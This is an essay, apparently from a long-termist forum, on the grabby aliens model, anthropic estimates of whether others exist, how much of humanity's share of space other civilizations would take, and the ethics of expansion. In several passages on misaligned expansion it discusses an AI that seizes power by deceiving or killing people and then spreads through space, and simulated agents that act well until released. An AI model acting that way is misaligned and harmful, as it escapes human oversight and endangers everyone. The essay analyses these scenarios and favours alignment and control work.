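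If a planet gets through *n* hard steps within a time *T*, each step takes *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however hard it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, with 1.1 billion still to go, which suggests 3.9 hard steps. But life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate for *n*, the power in their model, and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible; two intervals from one planet can't support a much more precise estimate.

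They estimate the rate by assuming that today's date is a typical birth date for a grabby civilization. Humans have not become grabby and may never do so, but our date can still count as data. They compare it to standing on an unfamiliar planet and sensing that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half metre. You can infer that the gravity is about as strong as on Mars, whether or not you actually jump. The comparison doesn't show that our date is typical, which critics dispute.

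**The speed.** In the model, grabby civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe at the average birth date. Their territories would usually look much larger in the sky than the full moon, so it needs explaining that we see none. Consider a civilization that set out a billion years ago at speed *s*. Its light fills a sphere, and its ships fill a smaller sphere inside that one. Anyone who can see it but is not yet inside its territory must be in the shell between the two, which makes up

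1 – (*s*/*c*)³

of the larger sphere, where *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light the shell is 87.5% of the sphere, at 90% it is 27%, and at 99% it is only 3%. So if these civilizations are fast, most places from which we could have seen one are places where it would already have replaced us.

Hanson and colleagues find that the empty sky is strong evidence against grabby civilizations traveling at less than about a third of the speed of light, and they conclude that these civilizations travel at more than half of it. We would also see an empty sky if there were no grabby civilizations, so it is evidence about their speed only if we already accept that they are common.

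### What the model predicts

In the published version, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of the scenarios behind these ranges look like this:

| | Power of 6, half the speed of light | Power of 12, three quarters of the speed of light |
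|---|---|---|
| Middle half of birth dates, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Middle half of waiting times until we meet another | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Shortest 1% of waiting times | Under 19 million years | Under 6 million years |

At the paper's density of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light-years), the number of galaxies converts to a distance of about 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years between the starting points of neighbouring civilizations. A region the size of the affectable universe would contain about 1,300 to 380,000 of them. The nearest would be far too distant to affect anyone now alive, but well within reach of an expanding superintelligence.

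The model also limits the number of quiet civilizations, which are advanced but do not visibly expand. If they were common and even a modest share turned grabby, one would probably have taken our region by now. With a power of six, we should expect one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than one in 10,000 turns grabby. We should expect one to be active there today only if fewer than one in ten million does, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. Hoping to hear from a nearby civilization therefore conflicts with hoping that humanity will expand, because the same low odds of turning grabby presumably apply to us.

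### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 for the Center on Long-Term Risk and got a different answer on whether others exist. He put prior probabilities on eight parameters instead of fixing three. The eight include the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable, the share of civilizations that turn grabby, and their speed, for which his median is half the speed of light. He used three priors for the number of hard steps, which he calls bullish, balanced and bearish about how easily civilizations arise. He chose the balanced one to give an expected value of about one civilization per volume the size of the observable universe, in line with earlier estimates.

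He then updated on our date, Earth's age, its remaining habitable time and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. How to update depends on the anthropic rule. The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each hypothesis by the number of civilizations in our position, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) weights it by their share of the reference class. For example, a crowded universe might have 1,000 civilizations, ten of them in our position, and a sparse one might have two, one of them in our position. SIA favours the crowded universe by 10 to 1, while SSA favours the sparse one by 50 to 1, because half of its civilizations are in our position, compared with a hundredth of those in the crowded universe.

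Cook reports these probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe:

| Rule and reference class | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, observers in civilizations that are not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers, including those in grabby civilizations | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA with the first of these reference classes when they treated our date as a typical draw. Cook says their main result fails to replicate because, under that same rule, our future light cone (the part of the future we can affect) probably contains no grabby civilizations.

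The third row reflects a difficulty with the grabby hypothesis. If grabby civilizations fill their galaxies with people, nearly everyone who ever lives will live in one, so it is surprising that we don't. The reasoning that makes our date look typical can therefore make our circumstances look very unusual, depending on whom we compare ourselves with.

SIA makes it almost certain that other civilizations exist, but it also makes it less likely that our own descendants will expand. Each grabby civilization leaves less room for civilizations like ours, so SIA favours worlds where few civilizations turn grabby. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that 1% do and that all do would end up favouring 1% by 100 to 1.

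Cook also describes the simulated world that best fits the evidence under either rule. About 2.5% of its civilizations turn grabby, 7,000 grabby civilizations appear per volume the size of the observable universe, and they travel at 80% of the speed of light. They already hold 22% of space, but the median wait until one is visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million. Under SSA, we are still more likely to be alone overall, because the many worlds where we are alone together outweigh crowded ones like this.

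### Why red dwarfs matter so much

Under SSA, the answer depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, most civilizations arise around stars fairly like the Sun, and we appeared at an ordinary time, so we don't need grabby civilizations to explain when we appeared. If they can, we appeared very unusually early, unless something prevents later civilizations from arising.

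Red dwarfs are dim, so a planet must orbit close to one to have liquid water. At that distance, one side of the planet will probably always face the star, and flares may expose the planet to radiation or strip its atmosphere. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out such planets on these grounds assumes that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets, for instance, seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems would matter less. An intermediate possibility is that life around long-lived stars has less room or a slower metabolism. According to a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk report, we would then look less early, and the case for many aliens under SSA would be weaker.

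Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues also reason incorrectly from our existence. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets with its lifespan, but then judge how early we are among civilizations on planets of every lifespan. If we include planets of every lifespan in both steps and allow for very long-lived ones, Earth's short history suggests few hard steps, because many hard steps would have put nearly all civilizations on the long-lived planets. Cook concludes that many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets are incompatible.

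Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, answers that this largely restates the puzzle. He had already argued that, without a deadline, we must assume either few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets. He also objects to Cook's priors. The three for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3, and the median for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, whereas Hanson puts the median planet's lifetime at 5,000 billion. Someone who starts out nearly sure that no habitable planets are long-lived will not learn much about whether such planets are compatible with many hard steps.

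Hanson then distinguishes two reasons why our planet's short life is evidence for a low maximum lifetime. First, a low maximum means there are fewer other planets we could have found ourselves on. This effect is modest, a factor of ten for every hundredfold change in the maximum. Second, under the power law, a planet's chance of producing a civilization rises steeply with its lifetime. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts 100 billion years is 64 million times as likely to produce one as a planet that lasts 5 billion. Hanson says a deadline cancels this second effect.

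The deadline set by grabby civilizations cancels most, but not all, of the advantage that planets around long-lived stars have over Earth. If planets first became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations will have filled the universe by 20 billion, a planet around a red dwarf has up to 15 billion years for advanced life to evolve. That is three times as long as Earth has, so six hard steps are still 3⁶, or 729, times as likely there. A deadline makes our situation far less strange, but it would be less strange still if red dwarf planets were barren.

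Cook's results with other priors fit this. In one run, he gave the maximum lifetime a median of 500 billion years and only a 0.3% chance of being below 10 billion. After the update, that chance rose to 55%, and the probability that we are alone was 58%. In another, he used very broad priors and required that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. The probability that we are alone was then 59% if he assumed that no grabby civilization is visible, or 40% if he assumed only that we are not inside one's territory.

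Hanson is therefore right that the 85% depends heavily on the priors, and Cook is right that a deadline is neither the only good explanation for when we appeared nor clearly the best one. Evidence of advanced life, or even of stable long-term habitability, around red dwarfs would make an SSA reasoner much more inclined to expect other civilizations. It would make little difference to an SIA reasoner, who would expect them either way.

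### When civilizations meet

Cook prefers to set anthropic probabilities aside and ask how to act, given that exact copies of us elsewhere may be making the same choice. The answer depends on one's values. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, should act as if others almost certainly exist, though only around 40 in a region the size of the affectable universe. An average utilitarian should act as if we are probably alone, because one civilization can do little to change average welfare in a crowded universe.

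These recommendations don't account for what happens when civilizations meet, so Cook adds two toy models. In the first, there is some chance that all the grabby civilizations in our future light cone fight for the whole of it. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the space it holds. The winner gets everything it could have reached if it had been alone, and the losers get nothing.

For example, a civilization from Earth travelling at 80% of the speed of light could reach 0.8³, or 51%, of the affectable universe if nobody else were there, but would hold 10% in a peaceful, crowded one. A war would give it a 10% chance of holding the full 51%, or 5.1% on average. War therefore cuts our expected share of a crowded universe by about half but doesn't change our share of an empty one. The more likely war is, the more a total utilitarian should focus on the possibility that we are alone.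 Cook finds that this possibility becomes the main consideration only if the probability of war is very high.

The second model is about trade. An average utilitarian civilization can spend resources on something another civilization wants, and in return the other civilization improves the lives of *x* times as many beings as those resources could have helped at home. The average utilitarian accepts whenever *x* is above 1. Under one of Cook's assumptions about how good the offers are, it could make such trades with the civilizations holding 37% of all the space that grabby civilizations hold, and could get an *x* of at least 2 from those holding 14%. Under a more generous assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%. If such good trades are available, an average utilitarian should also act as if there are many other civilizations, since trade gives it influence over far more than its own territory.

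Both results depend on numbers that Cook chose for illustration, and nobody knows how likely war between galactic civilizations would be. The war model also leaves out the possibility that the two sides reach an agreement to avoid fighting. Still, the models show that how much neighbours should matter to our plans depends on their likely behaviour as well as their expected number.

### Challenges to the assumptions

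In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that there may have been no hard steps. Something that seems to have evolved only once may have evolved several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and shut out later ones. They attribute the timing of human evolution to changes in Earth's environment, such as the slow rise of oxygen, rather than to a run of luck. A commenter on *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* makes a similar point about oxygen and the cooling of Earth's crust, and notes that estimates of the number of hard steps range from dozens to one or none.

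Hanson's model can allow for some delay while a planet's environment becomes suitable, which shortens the time available for hard steps. But if such delays explain all of the timing, the power law disappears. Civilizations would then appear a few billion years after their planets formed, long-lived planets would lose most of their advantage, and humans would look much less early. This would weaken the argument for a deadline, but not the argument that other civilizations exist. If intelligence evolves fairly reliably once conditions allow it, there should be more of them, which makes it harder to explain why none has reached us.

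In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Vinding (2024) questions whether expanding civilizations would be visible. He describes "quiet expansionist" aliens that spread widely without conspicuously changing the space they occupy or immediately preventing life from arising there. A civilization might do this to stay unified across great distances, or to learn from younger civilizations by watching them develop. If he is right, we can infer very little from the empty sky about how fast aliens travel, and an alien civilization may already occupy our region.

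Hanson and colleagues consider part of this possibility. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed so far, they expect slower expansion and many long circular arcs across the sky at the edges of alien territories. Astronomers could look for these arcs. But Hanson and colleagues still assume that we would know if we were inside such a territory, which Vinding doubts. His hypothesis is hard to test, and it requires every faction of a vast civilization to stay inconspicuous for a very long time.

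A commenter on *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, which concerns the astronomer David Kipping's scepticism about the model, suggests that an unusually early civilization could prevent others from colonizing space throughout a region extending far beyond its own galaxy. Almost every civilization there would then stay quiet rather than turn grabby. Such a ban would be the closest thing in this literature to a physically enforced cosmic norm, and an AI that set out to fill the galaxies could discover it by breaking it. There is no evidence for such a ban, and from Earth a universe with one would look the same as an empty universe.

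The newest estimate makes no assumptions about expansion. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, start from the equation that astronomers use to estimate the number of communicating civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets where life begins. They argue that humanity should count as one observed case. If the expected number of such civilizations in the observable universe is *m*, the chance of at least one is

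1 – e^(–*m*).

This is below 5% when *m* is less than 0.051, so they reject any smaller value. They then take the wide range of estimates that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord published in 2018 and cut off everything below the limit. The share of the range with fewer than one expected civilization falls from 26% to 2.4%. For our own galaxy it falls only from 48% to 32%.

The remaining 97.6% is the share of the range in which the *expected* number of civilizations in the observable universe exceeds one. Baak and Snoek present it as showing that solitude is unlikely, but it is not the probability that anyone else exists. By their formula, given that there is at least one civilization, the chance of another is 42% if we expect one and 69% if we expect two.

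Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed, and it faces a particular difficulty if the universe is much larger than the part we can see. If there were a million regions the size of the observable universe, with only 0.00001 civilizations expected in each, about ten civilizations would exist in total. Each would almost certainly be alone in its region, and each would count at least one civilization there, itself. If they applied Baak and Snoek's limit, all ten would wrongly reject the true value of 0.00001. An SIA reasoner would still count our existence as evidence for a more crowded universe, but an SSA reasoner would not, so the new estimate does not avoid the disagreement that divides Cook's results.

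## How much of our share of space others would take without us

If other civilizations are expanding, they would settle some of the space that a civilization from Earth would otherwise have settled. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone in 2050, before anyone has built an AI that could carry on alone. If another civilization reaches a galaxy three billion years later than our descendants would have and fills it with flourishing people, someone who cares impartially about everything that exists shouldn't count that galaxy as a loss. Yet people often argue for preventing such disasters by counting every galaxy our descendants would have settled as lost. How much would be lost without us depends on how much of our share others would take and what they would do with it.

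### Finnveden's estimate

In 2019, Finnveden estimated how much others would take. A simplified version of his argument compares three hypotheses, in which an expanding civilization appears once per 10¹⁰ stars, once per 10²⁰ or once per 10³⁰. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so on the first hypothesis there would be a trillion such civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now. On the second there would be about a hundred, and it isn't so surprising that none has arrived. On the third we are almost certainly alone.

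The empty sky is little help in deciding between the second and third hypotheses. But in a large enough universe, there would be ten billion times as many exact copies of us if the second were true as if the third were. Anyone who counts those copies, as evidence or as agents who will all make the same choice, should multiply the weight of the second hypothesis relative to the third by ten billion.

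The full calculation replaces the three hypotheses with a continuous range. Let *f* be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilization that spreads to other galaxies. Finnveden begins with a very wide range of guesses, deliberately tilted towards an empty universe: his median is that life begins once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. He calculates that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets were old enough and near enough for a civilization from any of them to have reached us already. The chance that none did is

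(1 – *f*)^(1.7 × 10¹⁶).

This is about 18% if *f* is 10⁻¹⁶, but about 3 in 100 million if *f* is 10⁻¹⁵. The absence of aliens therefore rules out high values of *f*, while counting copies gives very low values almost no weight. The median is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Finnveden then simulated civilizations expanding at 80% of the speed of light. On average, others had already taken 95% of the space we could reach before we got there, leaving us 5%. If we never came, others would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would go unused.

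These averages hide a lot of variation. At the median value of *f*, we get only 0.5% of the reachable space, and without us others would take almost all of that 0.5%. Emptier universes are less likely but affect the average more, because we would get much more space in them. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that we would get 2% of the reachable space and others would take all of it without us, and a 10% chance that we would get 32% and others would take half. Our expected share is 5%, and others would take 3.4 percentage points of it, or 68%, even though they would most likely take all of it.

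When Finnveden varied his assumptions about travel speeds and the timing of planets and civilizations, the recovered fraction ranged from 49% to 81%. He later gave 30% to 95% as the range he found believable.

### Riché's estimates

Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, uses "civ-saturation" for the hypothesis that if humanity does not use the space available to it, others will claim most of that space. He takes Finnveden's 64% as a conservative estimate and 84% as his best guess. He got the higher figure by measuring areas on a graph from Cook's simulations, so it depends on all of Cook's priors and is less precise than it looks. He describes the hypothesis as "84% correct", but the number is an expected share of resources, not a probability.

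In a simple model from the same series, a few rivals are enough to take much of the space we could reach. The model assumes that all civilizations start at the same moment, in random places, and travel at the speed of light. If an average of *D* others could reach a given point, the chance that none could is e^(–*D*). The nearest civilization gets each point, so by symmetry we would get (1 – e^(–*D*))/*D* of the space within our reach.

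| Average number of others that could reach a point | Part of our reachable space that we would get | Part that would stay empty without us | Part of our share that would go unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 5% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.05% |

Three rivals are enough to produce the 16% loss in Riché's best guess. The universe goes from almost empty to almost full as *D* rises a thousandfold, and guesses about how often life begins span a far wider range than that. So the estimate depends mostly on the total weight we give to crowded universes.

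### Why the estimates depend on counting copies

Causal decision theorists don't count their copies' choices as their own, so the original guesses still apply for them. Finnveden's guess gives a 99% chance of fewer than three civilizations per reachable region, and Riché concludes that others would recover at most 1% of our share. Cook's guess puts that chance at 50%, so others would recover at most 50%. Riché expects the true figures to be lower, because we would get the most space in the universes where we are alone. He therefore thinks civ-saturation is mostly false for a causal decision theorist.

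This isn't quite right, because a causal decision theorist can also accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), which gives as much extra weight to universes with many copies of us as counting the copies' decisions does. So the high estimates fail only for people who neither accept SIA nor count the copies' decisions. Someone who did both would give a universe with ten times as many copies 100 times the weight, which looks like a mistake.

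Riché also argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should act on the evidential one, because their choice matters much more under that theory. If we have a million copies, even 1% confidence in evidential decision theory gives it about 10,000 times the influence of the causal theory. He concedes this comparison is not fully rigorous. It also favors whichever theory assigns the largest stakes, almost regardless of how plausible that theory is, and I would want much better reasons before letting a view with 1% confidence determine how we act.

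Whichever way we count, the recovered fraction might be higher because another civilization could arise on Earth. If a pandemic killed only humans, another species might build one in the billion years or so before the planet becomes uninhabitable. That civilization could settle nearly everything we would have settled, even if there were no others in the universe. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts this is likely. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on an online forum, he suggested that evolution may have no general tendency to produce cultures that accumulate technology.

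However, other civilizations would arrive later than we would, perhaps 40 billion years later in some places, and many stars would have burned out by then. Riché guesses that this lowers his 84% to about 79%.

### What our absence would cost

Let *r* be the fraction of our share that others would take. Let *s* be the value they would create per unit of resources, where a civilization from Earth would create 1. If no civilization from Earth expands, the loss is

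1 – *rs*.

| Value others create per unit (*s*) | Loss if *r* = 0.50 | Loss if *r* = 0.64 | Loss if *r* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| –1 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.84 |

In the last row, others do as much harm as we would do good, so our absence is worse than if the space had stayed empty. If *r* is 0.64, someone who expects both us and the others to do more harm than good should want us to expand only if the others would be more than about 1.6 times as harmful per unit of space as we would.

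Civ-similarity is the hypothesis that *s* is close to 1. Riché guesses that it is between 0.95 and 0.99, but his 80% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 2. He uses 0.9 in his calculations, which gives *rs* of about 0.75. Preventing extinction would then have a quarter of the long-run value it would have in an empty universe. MacAskill said in the symposium that considerations like this could reduce that value by at most a factor of ten, but that they had long been one of his reasons to favour improving the future over preventing extinction.

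The formula assumes that value grows in proportion to resources and that it doesn't matter who creates it. Both assumptions are easy to doubt. MacAskill describes a future in which a very large population lives extremely well for five billion years but never leaves the solar system. If value were proportional to resources, this future could have less than one part in 10²² of the value available, since we could reach about that many stars. He finds that hard to believe, and so do I. If a good future in one solar system is worth a large part of what is possible, losing it might be very bad even if aliens would use every star we left behind. Someone who cares specifically about humanity's survival should also set *s* near 0, however well the aliens would live.

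The formula also leaves out the people alive today, who would die in most of the disasters in question. Their loss would be just as great if others settled distant galaxies.

### Extinction compared with misaligned expansion

If an AI kills everyone on Earth and then spreads through space, humanity is extinct, but our share of space does not become available to others. MacAskill therefore distinguishes human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth remains, including AI. Most discussions of the risk from AI concern human extinction without total extinction. MacAskill put the chance that this century takes us past the point of no return for total extinction at roughly 1–5%.

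Suppose a misaligned AI takes the same space we would have taken and creates *m* per unit of resources. It is worse than our absence when

*m* < *rs*.

With *r* at 0.84, the threshold is 0.84 if others would create as much value as we would, and 0.42 if they would create half as much. An AI that turned everything into paperclips would create nothing of value, so it would be worse than total extinction if others would create any value with the space. If the universe were otherwise empty, the two would be equally bad.

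This changes how the benefits of preventing extinction compare with those of alignment. Suppose that an expanding civilization from Earth has a 50% chance of being aligned, that an aligned one creates 1 per unit and that a misaligned one creates nothing. Suppose also that other civilizations face the same odds, so they create 0.5 per unit on average. The gains for each unit of our share are:

| Change | In an empty universe | If others would take 84% |
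|---|---|---|
| A civilization from Earth expands instead of going extinct | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| A misaligned expansion becomes an aligned one | 1 | 1 |
| A misaligned AI dies out instead of expanding | 0 | 0.42 |

Alignment goes from twice as valuable as survival to 12.5 times as valuable. Alignment keeps its full value because the difference between using our share well and badly does not depend on who would otherwise have had it. Where to spend money also depends on how much each sort of work can change the odds.

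The last row is the most uncomfortable result. Riché uses "Plan B" for work on what happens if alignment fails, which could include making a misaligned AI less likely to expand. He speculates that trying to control early misaligned AIs could do harm, because an AI strong enough to destroy humanity but too weak to survive afterwards would leave space free for others, whereas a stronger successor might take it. He rightly thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall. Controlling early AIs may save everyone alive and allow more time for alignment, and the case against it rests on guesses about *m*, *r* and *s* that could each be badly wrong.

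### How little value a misaligned AI might create

An AI can fail to do what its makers want and still have worthwhile goals, so misalignment alone doesn't imply that *m* is zero. The paperclip maximizer makes it easy to assume otherwise. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this stereotype plays a major role in the belief that unaligned AI would create very little value, though its evidence for this is a Twitter poll.

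In an extreme example, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that we simulate Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than our own. We then show its members the real world and hand them control. They would be an unaligned AI in the sense that nobody had designed them to do what we want, but they might have friendships, art and moral concerns of their own. If we otherwise faced a substantial risk of extinction, giving them control might be better than taking that risk.

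We would still have to choose the right civilization. One proposal is to release the simulated people only if they would do the same for others in their position. This would reward generosity, but a civilization that released anyone might hand everything to a cruel successor. We would therefore have to predict how the simulated people would judge another civilization, which would in turn be judging others. We could test them extensively, but they might work out that they were in a simulation and behave well until we released them.

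These simulated people are close to being aliens, so *m* for them might be about as high as *s*. We can infer little from this about the AIs that companies train, which learn from human writing, and that may make them more like us than aliens are. But an AI that seizes power has probably deceived or killed people to do it, which is evidence of bad values. Christiano considers the question of which AIs would be good successors urgent and neglected, but according to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he concludes that aligned AI is preferable.

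### Whether we should expect to be typical

The main argument for civ-similarity is an appeal to mediocrity. If we know nothing that sets us apart from other expanding civilizations, we should expect them to create about as much value as we would. Riché adds that because we understand the far future so poorly, learning whether a civilization descends from humans or aliens should barely change our estimate of what it will do.

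Finnveden's reasoning implies that other civilizations are not only numerous but also somewhat more like us than we would otherwise expect. When we count copies of ourselves, we give extra weight to universes where civilizations arise in roughly the way ours did. This makes it more likely that life elsewhere is based on RNA and that other species fight wars. But civilizations could share our chemistry, and even a history of war, without sharing our moral values.

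At the symposium, Tyler John, a philosopher and AI researcher, called the civ-similarity hypothesis implausible. He said he can partly steer what humans do in the future towards the outcomes he judges best, but has no control over what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns how much value we should expect each civilization to create, not how much anyone can influence it.

Riché is right about the definition. Aliens presumably have reformers of their own, so our ability to steer our future doesn't show that it will go better than theirs. John's point is a good reason to work on the quality of our future, but the formula already implies that we should. John also thinks that a spacefaring civilization from Earth will by default achieve only about 0.0001% of its potential value, because the best uses of resources are so specific. If aliens do equally badly, *s* is 1 when we compare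 them with our default future and almost 0 when we compare them with the best one. John and Riché therefore disagree about similarity but agree that improving the future deserves more emphasis relative to survival.

MacAskill raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose our future has an expected value of *V*, which concerted effort could raise or lower. It would be arbitrary to assume that the aliens' future also has an expected value of exactly *V*. He suggested comparing our prospects with those of a randomly drawn civilization instead, and we might reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse. Riché replied that this matters little if our actions change *V* by less than 1%, but could matter a great deal to someone choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

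The comparison also depends on what makes a future good. If any sufficiently intelligent species can discover moral truths, aliens may be as likely to find them as we are, but humans have a head start if "good" means what we would endorse after careful reflection. Suppose there is an 80% chance that other civilizations would come to share our considered values and create a value of 1 per unit, and a 20% chance that they would create nothing we value. Then *s* is 0.8, and with *r* at 0.84 the loss from our absence about doubles, from 0.16 to 0.33.

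### Selection for values that favour expansion

Other expanding civilizations are an unrepresentative sample of all civilizations. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler 2023) argues that some values are better suited to expansion than others, so the civilizations with the most space will tend to have those values. A civilization that values settling new places for its own sake would probably spread farther than one that regards settlement as a kind of pollution.

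Buhler separates selection between civilizations from selection within them. Within a civilization, the groups that expand fastest gain the most resources, and the leading settlers far from home may come to value whatever keeps them in the lead. This selection could continue for a very long time unless the civilization fixes its values early, for instance by building an AI that preserves them. Only selection between civilizations would then remain, and Buhler expects it to be much weaker.

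Buhler admits that the thesis is almost trivially true and that the main uncertainty is how strong the effect is. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to create rich and happy lives should expand nearly as eagerly as agents who only want to spread, because they can take the space first and create the happy lives later. The speed of light also limits how much more space an eager civilization can take. A fanatical civilization expanding at 99.9% of that speed covers less than 3% more volume than a reluctant one expanding at 99%. One commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* judged selection between civilizations extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, noting that the people competing to control advanced AI seem more power-hungry than average, but not drastically.

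Strong selection within civilizations would support civ-similarity. Our descendants would go through the same process as everyone else's, so all expanding civilizations would grow more alike, though possibly by losing much of what we care about. But with selection between civilizations, we could be much better than the average competitor if we fixed good values early while most of the universe went to civilizations that cared only about expansion.

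Evolution and culture may give many species some concern for others, but if most of them lose control of their AIs, those AIs will do most of the expanding. For example, if only 30% of expanding civilizations are aligned and the rest create nothing of value, *s* is at most about 0.3 compared with an aligned civilization from Earth, even if every species began with values as good as ours.

### Locusts

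The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the most extreme result of such competition in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He starts from Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy their competitors' strategies. A utilitarian racing a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how it finally uses them.

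Carlsmith's "locusts" could break this assumption. They want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn nearly all of a galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximizer would both refuse to do that, since they want resources left to use, and they could agree not to race so wastefully. Neither could make such an agreement with the locusts, because the locusts want to burn the galaxy. Good agents might also lose for other reasons, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile biological humans.

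How much this matters depends partly on whether defending a galaxy is easier than conquering it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier, and that failing to prepare for locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value.

The effect of locusts on our formula also depends on whether we could hold our own territory. Suppose *s* would be 1 without locusts, and that they ruin 20% of whatever space others take in our absence. Others then recover 0.84 × 0.8, or 0.67, of the value. If we could have kept the locusts out of our share, the loss from our absence is 0.33. But if they would have ruined 20% of our share too, we would have secured only 0.8, and the loss is 0.13.

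## Whether expansion wrongs the civilizations it displaces

The formula 1 – *rs* compares total value, regardless of whose it is. If aliens would have used a galaxy as well as we will, taking it from them loses no value by that measure, just as a theft loses none if the thief enjoys the money as much as the owner would have. But the aliens might still object. Wronging someone means giving a particular party a justified complaint, which is different from making the world worse, and expansion could do either without the other.

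Whether anyone has a complaint depends on how the expansion displaces them. There are four cases:

1. Settlers invade a region where others already live.
2. They take empty space that an existing civilization would have reached later.
3. They take empty space before a later arrival appears.
4. They occupy the place where a civilization would have arisen, so that it never exists.

The literature on the last two is thin, because most writers on the ethics of contact discuss civilizations that already exist when they meet.

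### A head start of a billion years

Suppose that space is static and that two civilizations start 2 billion light-years apart. Both expand at 0.8 of the speed of light and stop where they meet, as civilizations do in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). If they set out at the same time, each gets 1 billion light-years of the line between them. If the first sets out a billion years earlier, it covers 0.8 billion light-years before the second sets out. They then split the remaining 1.2 billion equally, so the first gets 1.4 billion in total and the second gets 0.6 billion.

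If two civilizations start a distance *D* apart and expand at the same speed *v*, and the first has a head start *h*, the first gets (*D* + *vh*)/2 of the line between them and the second gets (*D* – *vh*)/2. When *vh* is 40% of *D*, the second gets 30% of the line. In three dimensions, the border curves around the second civilization. If both kept expanding forever and nobody else existed, the second would also end up with 30% of all the space they held.

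Two of the four cases occur in this one expansion. The first civilization takes 0.8 billion light-years before the second appears, then another 0.6 billion in competition with it.

If the first civilization has a head start of 2.5 billion years, its ships reach the second's home just as the second would have set out, so the second never expands. The ships find a whole society preparing to leave, which makes their arrival an invasion. With a head start of 3 billion years, they arrive 500 million years earlier. If the planet's history resembles Earth's, its most complex animals still live in the sea at that point, and the ships' arrival prevents a civilization from ever developing there.

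A well-meaning first civilization that wanted to stop halfway couldn't do so by waiting until it saw the second one expanding. With the billion-year head start, its leading ships pass the midpoint 1.25 billion years after launch. Light from the second civilization's departure reaches them 1.67 billion years after launch, when they are 0.33 billion light-years past the midpoint and about 83 million years from meeting the other fleet. The first civilization would have to leave room in advance for neighbours it had no evidence of, or hand back territory it had already settled.

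Looking for planets with life would help, since a planet's atmosphere may show chemical signs of life long before a civilization arises there. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, argue that we have a moral duty to search for other intelligent beings. That duty seems especially strong for anyone about to launch ships they can't recall.

### Who could complain

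The inhabitants of an invaded region have the clearest complaint, because they could lose their homes or lives. It is less clear who counts as an inhabitant. Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* asks whether Mars would belong to the Martians even if they were only microbes, and Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* asks whether our obligations to aliens would depend on their intelligence. A plausible answer is that any creature that can suffer has a complaint against being hurt, but only creatures with plans have a complaint against losing room to expand. Microbes would then have neither complaint, though we may have other reasons to leave them alone.

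An existing civilization that loses empty space has a weaker case. *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case, involved a similar dispute over a fox. Post was chasing the fox with his hounds when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed it and carried it off. The court decided that the chase alone gave Post no right to the fox. A civilization whose ships have not left has less of a claim to a distant galaxy than Post had to the fox. Its complaint would be stronger if its rival took the galaxy only to keep the civilization out, or if the civilization needed the galaxy to survive.

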